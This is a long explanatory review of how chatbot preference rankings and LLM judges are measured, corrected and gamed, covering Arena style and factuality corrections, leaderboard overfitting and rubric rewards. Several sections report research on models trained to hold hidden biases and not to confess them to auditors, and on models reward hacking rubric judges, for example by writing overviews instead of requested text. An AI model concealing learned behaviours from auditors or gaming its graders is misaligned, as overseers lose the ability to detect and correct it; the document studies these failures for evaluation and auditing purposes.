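A language model judge's verdict may not reflect all the relevant information inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the answer that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. A probe, which is a small classifier trained with human labels on the judge's internal activations, agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

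Length could explain much of this success, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect.

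The gain was much smaller on Arena data, where the probe scored 63.1% and the order-averaged verdict 61.6%. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, reading their activations gave no advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram could change a verdict by editing activations midway through the network, but they don't claim that the judge itself used the information their probe found. A developer can use a probe to flag verdicts that are probably wrong, but not to find out what the judge rewards.

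### Which lesson the model learned

Even a complete description of the votes would not show what a model learns from them. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalise irrelevant remarks, or to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it, since both rules fit the data.

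Marks and colleagues ran an auditing contest in 2025 to find out whether people could uncover such a lesson. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which used a language model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to act on these beliefs and, through further training, to hide them. Because the biases were fictional, auditors could not find them by looking for known weaknesses of real reward models. Some teams failed to uncover them even after tens of hours of work.

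Later researchers tested automated methods on an open copy of this model, built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Kocher and colleagues compared the copy with the original Llama model without asking either about reward models. They gave both models 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at 30 positions in each text, listed the 100 words or word fragments whose scores as the next word were highest in the copy relative to the original. Words that appear on many of these 30,000 lists are clues to what the extra training taught the copy.

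The most frequent entries included several forms of "AI", along with "chocolate", "atomic" and the programming language "Kotlin". Together, the words pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The researchers already knew the biases when they matched them to the words, but an auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what it meant. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The method also requires the model's scores for every possible next word before and after the training, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

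*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead added a reviewer to the model itself. The reviewer is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. The researchers then switch them on and ask for an honest review, which can draw on the model's internal states. They trained the reviewer to report many kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, but gave it no examples of the 52 biases. Another version, trained without reward hacking or related topics, was equally accurate overall. The table compares this method with two alternatives.

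| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviewing itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the added reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Some of the written reviews named the bias behind an answer, such as a belief that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that put a country's population in brackets. An outside reader could not have known about that bias, so the reviewer must have drawn on something the model had learned.

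However, half of the answers in the test were biased. If only one in a hundred were biased, a reviewer with the same error rates would raise nearly five false alarms for every correct alarm. The best version also kept the extra weights on while it reread the conversation, which slightly changed the internal states it read. When it read the model's original states instead, its overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%.

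### Why real lessons may be harder to find

The model in the auditing contest may have been unusually easy to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring one country. They taught some models the behaviour through documents that described it, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues, and others through example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

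With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings of text, which the model under test then continued outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Preference training uses examples of better and worse answers rather than descriptions of a goal, so it probably resembles the harder case of learning from example conversations.

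Tools that read a model's internal states did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One of them, which pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread. A method that works well when its designers use it, as Kocher and colleagues' did, may therefore help less than expected in an actual investigation.

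These results are most relevant to models that hide what they have learned. Ordinary flattery is visible in a model's replies, and the agent reliably found it through chat alone. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent succeeded in 17 of 64 attempts, rising to 41 when it could read longer conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. The results are encouraging for developers worried about sycophancy, but they also show that a short chat can miss it.

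### How a rewarded habit spread unnoticed

A case at OpenAI shows how an unexplained reward can affect released models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed the increase while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, but didn't find it especially alarming.

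The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers that didn't.

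OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. The company also found many mentions in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. This can create a loop: a reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers become training examples, and those examples strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.

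All three parts of Li and colleagues' claim apply here. OpenAI didn't know what its reward favoured, the habit spread beyond the setting where it had been rewarded, and users saw the result before anyone understood it. But the habit was harmless, and OpenAI eventually traced it by comparing answers and rewards. The word "goblin" is also easy to search for. Had the reward favoured unjustified confidence, OpenAI would have had no single word to count, and fewer employees would have reported the problem.

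The goblins don't show that a model that learns to exploit one reward will become dishonest in other ways. That kind of spread would be much more serious, because a harmless-looking flaw in a preference goal could then lead to deception or sabotage. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on how narrow training can make models broadly misaligned. The paper is about fine-tuning in general, so it is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that votes for confident or well-formatted answers have this effect.

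Developers could catch some failures earlier by comparing versions of a model before release. Findeis and colleagues made such a comparison for Llama 4 Maverick after its release. They took the answers LMArena had published from the version Meta tested there, gave the same prompts to the public version, and had a language model compare each pair of answers. In nearly every pair, the Arena version's answer was longer, more heavily formatted and more enthusiastic. The two versions hardly differed in admitting limits or uncertainty.

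Such a comparison needs only the two sets of answers, which Meta could have produced before the launch. It would have shown what had changed, though not whether the changes were good or bad. The GPT-4o update likewise reached users partly because nobody had required the right test. Preference training does not make failures impossible to find.

No study in this literature has compared the harm caused by models trained on explained preferences with the harm caused by models trained on unexplained ones. The evidence supports a narrower version of Li and colleagues' claim, that unexplained preferences make any bad lessons a model learns from them harder to anticipate and trace. How dangerous this is depends on what the model learns.

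### Whether explanation helps those who game the score

Explaining preferences can also make them easier to exploit, as Li and colleagues showed with their judge profiles. They warned that others could use the analysis to build models with undesired behaviour, yet published the data, the code and an interactive demonstration. Developers might likewise use Movva and colleagues' finding about refusals to relabel the unsafe votes, or to train a model to refuse less and climb the rankings.

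None of these researchers measured whether publication does more good than harm. The answer probably depends on whether the preferences serve as a training goal or a public test. A training algorithm finds whatever raises the score by trial and error, as it did with the goblins, so describing the goal gives it no new advantage. The description also gives the developer a chance to correct the goal. A public benchmark is more exposed because competing developers can read the description and adapt.

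Even there, secrecy helps only if competitors can't learn the judge's preferences another way. Large developers can query an LLM judge thousands of times or study the votes that Arena shares with them, so a published profile adds little to what they know. It is more useful to smaller developers, independent researchers, and people deciding how much to trust a ranking.

The harm from publishing a judge's preferences also depends on what a developer must do to satisfy them. Any developer can quickly add headings if the published profile shows that headings win votes, but if it shows that the judge penalises severe errors, the developer has to remove those errors, or at least the ones the judge can detect. Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. Knowing the preferences of GPT-4-Turbo, which penalised severe errors most, helped far less than knowing those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.

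Benchmark operators can reduce the risk by publishing a weakness together with its correction, much as software companies do with security flaws. This works if they can change the judge or adjust the votes. A benchmark that keeps the same prompts and judge for years can't be protected this way, so a description of its judge stays useful to competitors as long as developers report its scores.

Audits need more secrecy. To make their models harder to investigate, Sheshadri and colleagues searched for prompts that led a model to confess its hidden behaviours, then trained it not to confess. Confessions became much rarer, but the models kept the behaviours. A developer who repeatedly trained a model until it passed an audit could produce the same result by accident. Publishing an audit's methods and findings doesn't have to cause this if the developer keeps some test prompts secret and doesn't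 train the model on the results.

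## Repairing preference rankings with style corrections, fact checks and stricter rules

Benchmark operators can address flaws in the votes without discarding them. They can estimate how much a known bias adds to a model's score and subtract it, add evidence that voters can't supply, restrict what developers submit, or change the formula that turns votes into ratings. Arena began correcting for style in 2024, and has since added fact checks and tightened its rules. Each repair also gives developers something new to adapt to.

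### Taking length out of the score

A single sentence in the prompt could once change a model's AlpacaEval win rate substantially. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested models with instructions to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

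Their correction estimates what the LLM judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three quantities:

P(model beats reference) = σ(strength + length + difficulty)

The strength term is the difference in strength between the two models. The difficulty term accounts for some prompts suiting the reference model better than others. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from extra length. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all the prompts.

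With this correction, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places. Among the leading models, open models that had gone through preference training fell the most, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

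Asking some models for detail still raised their scores after the correction. Claude 2.1 rose from 25.3% to 30.3%, though its longer answers may have been more useful.

The correction also created a new weakness. Suppose a developer cuts every bad answer to a few characters but keeps the good answers that are about as long as the reference. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected score was 3.7% and the corrected score was 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

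### Style control on Arena

Arena's version adds the style of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. For each battle,

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's estimated effect on votes. For length, z is first calculated as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or fragments of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the effects are comparable, which normally means measuring it in standard deviations.

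The estimated effect on the log-odds of winning was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, its log-odds of winning are 0.405, which is a lead of 70 points on Arena's scale. If its answers are always one unit longer than model B's but otherwise formatted the same way, length accounts for 0.249 of that, or 43 points. Subtracting it leaves 0.156, which is a lead of 27 points and a win rate of 54%.

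The table shows how the correction changed some models' places in August 2024.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS corrected its rankings for style, small models that wrote long, tidy answers dropped the most, and the leader kept its place. But Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features LMSYS included, so the correction involves a judgment about what counts as mere style.

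### What a style correction gets wrong

The votes come from ordinary model answers rather than an experiment that varied only the style, so each style coefficient also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany its feature. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists are often longer.

The regression can also remove credit for quality. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. If voters favour the answer because it is right, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length and subtract it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials.

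Style also matters more for some tasks than others. In August 2025, Arena made the ranking without style correction the default on its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

A developer can get around the correction by winning votes with a habit it doesn't measure. Tone was one until Arena introduced *Sentiment Control*, which used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale and added terms for tone and emoji count to the regression. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers had also done better than neutral ones, winning 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to mock them. After the combined correction for formatting, tone and emojis, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped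 in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Operators have kept finding more biases to correct. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more, both in battles that start from an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Unjustified confidence is the habit most likely to hide errors, but nobody has a way to count it as simply as headers or seconds.

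Arena says that rewarding style isn't wrong, because a chatbot has to communicate well. Clear headings may help someone understand a tax form better than an equally accurate block of text would. In that case, removing the whole effect of formatting would understate how useful the answer is. Arena worries more that an attractive answer can hide mistakes, which a correction for headings doesn't detect.

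Evidence also suggests that style distorts rankings less than feared. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) removed the multiple-choice options from five benchmarks with known answers and had a small OpenAI model pick the better of two answers without seeing the correct one. On four benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from a ranking by accuracy. Correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed the rankings, even though in almost 60% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. A weak judge can thus rank models quite well on problems it can't reliably solve.

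The judge in these tests had instructions to choose the answer it was more confident was correct, which Arena doesn't ask of its voters, and developers hadn't tuned the models to win these comparisons. Agreement was weakest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where 20% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When both responses were equally right or wrong, the judge tended to favour one that repeated itself after giving its final answer. A developer could easily train a model to do that.

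### Arena's factuality ranking

Asking voters to rate accuracy separately doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Style Over Substance* (2025) proposed giving models a separate Elo rating for each aspect of quality. This improved LLM judges' assessment of factual accuracy but made no significant difference with crowd workers. That fits the earlier finding that online workers overlook factual errors, especially in confident answers.

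Arena instead has software check the facts. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, for its text and search leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into single claims.
2. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current US president is 82" qualifies, and "the president is doing a good job" does not.
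3. Several search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.
4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The difference between the two averages becomes a fractional vote for the more accurate answer, and a larger gap counts for more.

One set of ratings then has to fit both kinds of vote. Instead of minimising the penalty on human votes alone, Arena minimises a weighted sum:

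(1 − w) × penalty on human votes + w × penalty on factual votes

It also adds a small term that discourages extreme ratings. The default w is 0.25.

With only two models, and ignoring that small term, the fitted win rate is the weighted average of the two results. A model that wins 55% of the human votes ties with its rival if it wins 35% of the factual ones, since 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 35 = 50. Each one-point advantage in human votes offsets a three-point disadvantage in factual votes. Arena expects the factual votes to keep unfactual models from the top of the ranking, but a model can still make up for a modest weakness in accuracy by winning more human votes.

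Answers without checkable claims need their own rules:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | Fractional vote based on the gap in accuracy |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | The battle counts only towards human preference |

An answer that makes no factual claims can do no worse than tie on the factual vote. This is reasonable when a model doesn't know something, but it also helps a model that would usually lose. If a model usually gets 30% of the factual vote, making no claims would raise its share to at least 50%. Arena's safeguard is the human vote, since people dislike unhelpful answers, but a developer could still look for requests where vague answers lose few votes.

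Padding may be a better way to game the score. An answer with four true claims and one false one averages about 80%. Adding five facts that everybody knows raises the average to 90% without correcting the mistake, and the extra length may win human votes too. Arena takes a plain average, so an error about a drug dose counts no more than an error about a film's release date. The check also skips claims that a web search can't settle. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model's claim that it ran some tests and they passed.

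### What the fact checks found

By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims, over 1.3 million from its text leaderboard and 700,000 from search. On the text leaderboard, 76% of battles contained at least one checkable claim, answers averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

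Human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. As the weight on factuality rose, most of the best-liked models lost points. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceX's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

The drop in the most popular models' scores doesn't show that voters reward falsehoods. When two measures are only weakly related, whatever leads on one will usually be closer to average on the other. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, a model two standard deviations above average in popularity would, on average, be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in accuracy. Its combined score would drop as the weight on facts rose, even if votes had nothing to do with errors.

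The trend over time is more informative. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's had also improved steadily in factuality. Google's and Anthropic's stayed at about the same level for a year, and Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. So models did become more popular without becoming more factual, as we would expect if developers were optimising for votes. They may have improved in other ways that people value, such as writing or coding. All these developers have also released newer models since.

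The factual ranking is off by default, and visitors who select it can't change the 25% weight on factual accuracy. Arena argues against a weight of 100% because a model could earn a perfect score by saying nothing, and because Arena's checkers are more pedantic than most people. Those are good reasons to keep counting human votes, but they don't justify leaving factual accuracy out of the ranking most people see.

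Arena also sells evaluations to developers whose ranks depend on that choice. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an investment research note, argues that this gives Arena a reason to be fair, because customers pay for a ranking that others trust. The paid product uses the same voting system as the public leaderboard. There is no evidence that customers influenced the default or the weight, but a company can treat every customer alike and still choose a formula that favours some of them. Letting users set the weight themselves would help, and Arena says its method allows this.

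### Rules for developers

No formula can correct for undisclosed private tests, so Singh and colleagues ended their audit of Arena with five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Not adopted: developers receive private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
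| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Remove proprietary, open-weight and open-source models in equal proportion | Not adopted: Arena gives possible reasons for retiring a model but sets no proportions |
| Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted: the chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with exceptions |
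| List every model that Arena removes | Adopted: Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena has changed more than the table shows. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply to the audit, LMArena had planned such a label only for developers testing more than ten models at once. A developer who gets an early listing must release the model publicly within two weeks, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs from the one tested.

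The rules let developers choose the best of many private versions. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for an anonymous test, though it usually collects more. The typical error in a rating is about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000, so luck affects ratings more in short tests. The preliminary label warns readers about this but doesn't correct the score.

Limiting developers to three versions would reduce the advantage of picking the best one. In the earlier example of versions that differ, the best of fifty scored about 47 points above the average, while the best of three would score about 18 above it. But Singh and colleagues suggested a limit on versions tested at the same time, so a developer could get around it by testing three, withdrawing them and testing three more. Publishing every score permanently would close that loophole. However, Singh and colleagues accept that private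 tests have legitimate uses, and developers might test less if every failed prototype became public. Arena would then lose some of the tests it now sells or learns from.

Arena has also acted against manipulation by voters. It limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. Someone could probably avoid this limit by rephrasing each prompt, because the software matches repeated prompts by their exact wording. Arena also discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, and since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

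### Showing developers less

A developer learns something from every score it sees. This has long been a problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions to be marked against the same hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. A team submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The combined list scores well on the hidden answers but no better than chance on new ones. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 hidden answers in which the displayed score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

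Blum and Hardt's ladder mechanism shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the team's best is 64%. A submission that scores 64.5% leaves the displayed score at 64%, and one that scores 65.2% changes it to 65%. The team can't see small lucky gains, so it can't combine them.

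With n hidden answers and k submissions, the possible error in the displayed score grows as follows:

ordinary leaderboard under this attack: √(k/n)
ladder: at most about (log k / n)^(1/3)

When submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's error becomes ten times as large, while the limit on the ladder's error rises by only 26%. Blum and Hardt also reran a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original system, so it did little harm to honest teams.

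The protection depends on each team having one account. Zheng showed that with M accounts, the error limit grows with the cube root of M, and a team that opens a new account for every submission faces no restriction. Zheng also estimates that the ladder needs around a million hidden answers to keep a leaderboard accurate to one percentage point.

On Arena, each private version has its own label and result, much like a new account. A ladder there would have to treat all of a developer's versions as one competitor and show a new score only when a version clearly beat the developer's previous best. Arena currently shares far more than that, giving developers the results and a sample of the conversations for each version.

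Even a strict ladder would only stop a developer from benefiting from chance. Fresh voters share many of the old voters' tastes, so a model that has learned to please the old voters will keep winning, and its score will be accurate by the ladder's standard. The method would do even less for AlpacaEval, because anyone can run the public prompts and the judge model privately.

### What a draw means

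Arena's founders counted a tie as half a win for each model. If a model trails its opponent by 400 points, the formula gives it about a 9% chance of winning, so a tie raises its rating considerably. This increase makes sense if the two answers show equal ability, but when both models correctly name the capital of France, their tie is very weak evidence of which is better at harder questions.

Researchers tested this idea in 2025 on three sets of arena battles. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. When they ignored draws in updating the ratings, all four rating systems they tried predicted battles 1% to 3% better in relative terms, even though those battles included draws. The gain is small, but ignoring draws would also stop a weak model from climbing by tying with strong ones on easy prompts. The same objection applies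 to the ties that Arena's factual ranking awards when only one answer makes claims.

### Ratings that copies cannot shift

A model's average win rate depends on how often each kind of prompt appears. Suppose a model wins 70% of battles on a coding prompt and 40% on a poetry prompt, for an average of 55%. If somebody submits nine more copies of the poetry prompt, the average falls to 43%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

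In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers chase such an average. Each simulated model had a level of competence in each of several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. In every round, the researchers added a new model chosen to get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the early prompts tested most. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build benchmarks, made the specialisation worse. The simulation assumes that developers care only about rank, so it shows the direction in which ratings push them but not how far real developers have moved that way.

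Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players. Two players each pick a model and try to beat each other. The third picks a prompt and scores higher when the two models' results differ widely. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice, and rate each model by what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. In the simulation, models optimized for this rating kept a broader range of skills.

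Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Deviation Ratings* that a related method is clone-invariant, meaning that an added exact copy of a model or prompt gets the same rating as the original and changes no other rating. A copy gives the players no new option, so it can't change what they would gain by switching.

On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, the method put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in a tie for first place, because each was strong at something different, such as generating code or summarising. Elo ratings computed from the same data were almost identical to a plain average. A four-way tie is accurate if no model is best at everything, but it's less useful to a customer who must choose one and less attractive to a company that wants to advertise first place.

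These methods need results for every model on every prompt, while an Arena prompt usually has answers from only two. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge to fill the gap, and warned that it might favour itself. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) spread the judging across 66 models and reported a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. Using many judges reduces the effect of any one model's biases, but not of biases they all share. Game-based ratings may also be easier to exploit with unusual prompts. The prompt player gains by separating strong models, so one odd question that only a certain model handles well could affect the ratings more than a hundred ordinary ones.

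Some voting rules also resist copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) discusses Ranked Pairs, which accepts head-to-head results in order from most lopsided to closest, skipping any that would create a circle. In the fasting-plan example, adding a rambling version of answer B moved B ahead of the more popular A under the usual formula. Ranked Pairs keeps A first, so nobody can change the winner by adding a weak copy. But A could still seriously harm the ill minority.

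## Judging models by stated criteria instead of overall preference

Style corrections, fact checks and submission rules keep the overall verdict on which answer is better and are meant to correct it. Developers can instead check whether an answer meets a stated standard, such as naming the right drug, passing a test or following a written rule. Someone still has to choose the standard, and a model can learn to meet it without doing what that person intended. The questions for each alternative are therefore who sets the standard, how someone would game it, and what evidence there is that it works.

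### Marking an answer item by item

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which a judge marks an answer item by item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training reward. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An LLM judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

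total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

The researchers gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a two-month-old baby. The rubric might have four items: see a doctor at once (essential), take the temperature properly (important), dress the baby lightly (optional) and don't give aspirin (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that meets every item except seeing a doctor scores 1.9/2.9, or 66%, the same as one that sends the parent to a doctor and avoids aspirin but omits the other two. Meeting less important items can offset a dangerous omission, as it can in a vote, but anyone who reads the rubric can see the problem and raise the weight for seeing a doctor.

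The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 with 5,000 clinical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in several ways on 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating by a judge | 23.9% |
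| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, so much of the benefit comes from knowing what a good answer contains. The rubric methods in the table also keep some overall judgment, because the judge reads the rubric and then gives the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10. Adding up the rubric items with fixed weights did less well overall, and using the same generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse still.

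GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both assigned the training rewards and graded the main tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that it scores highly. Training with rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% (relative) over training with plain overall ratings. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam where presentation can't earn marks. The two tests cover different subjects, but the smaller gain is probably the safer guide to how much the models learned.

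A checklist is a simpler rubric that breaks one instruction into separate requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) wanted each requirement to be objective and to cover only one aspect of quality, because crediting a bad answer often does more damage in training than failing to credit a good one. The checklists were better when the language model saw candidate answers before writing them. Of the training methods they compared, only checklists improved a Qwen model on all five benchmarks, including gains of 6 points on InFoBench, which tests instruction-following, and 3 points on Arena-Hard.

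In early runs, some models wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. An overview of a cover letter can mention the job, the applicant's experience and the closing date, and so appear to meet every requirement. Developers in an earlier project dealt with a similar problem by adding three hand-picked instructions to their reward model. But someone has to notice a trick like this before anyone can write a criterion against it.

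### How models learn to pass a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's progress on a rubric is real. They trained the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then rechecked the answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

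exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the model's new credits were errors by the judge. This is a low estimate, because a credit counted as an error only if every checker rejected it. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge.

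The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted an answer that gave only some of them, such as a dose without the required maximum. In 35%, the judge gave credit for a point the answer didn't state. In 29%, it accepted something on the same topic in place of the exact claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes this kind of gaming less effective but still leaves all three kinds of mistakes open to exploitation.

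A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. When the stronger judge was used in training, leading models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but leading models that judged without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and many required only that a point be present, so adding another claim could raise the score and seldom lowered it. Judges without a rubric have biases too, but their usual bias toward longer answers would have favoured the trained model.

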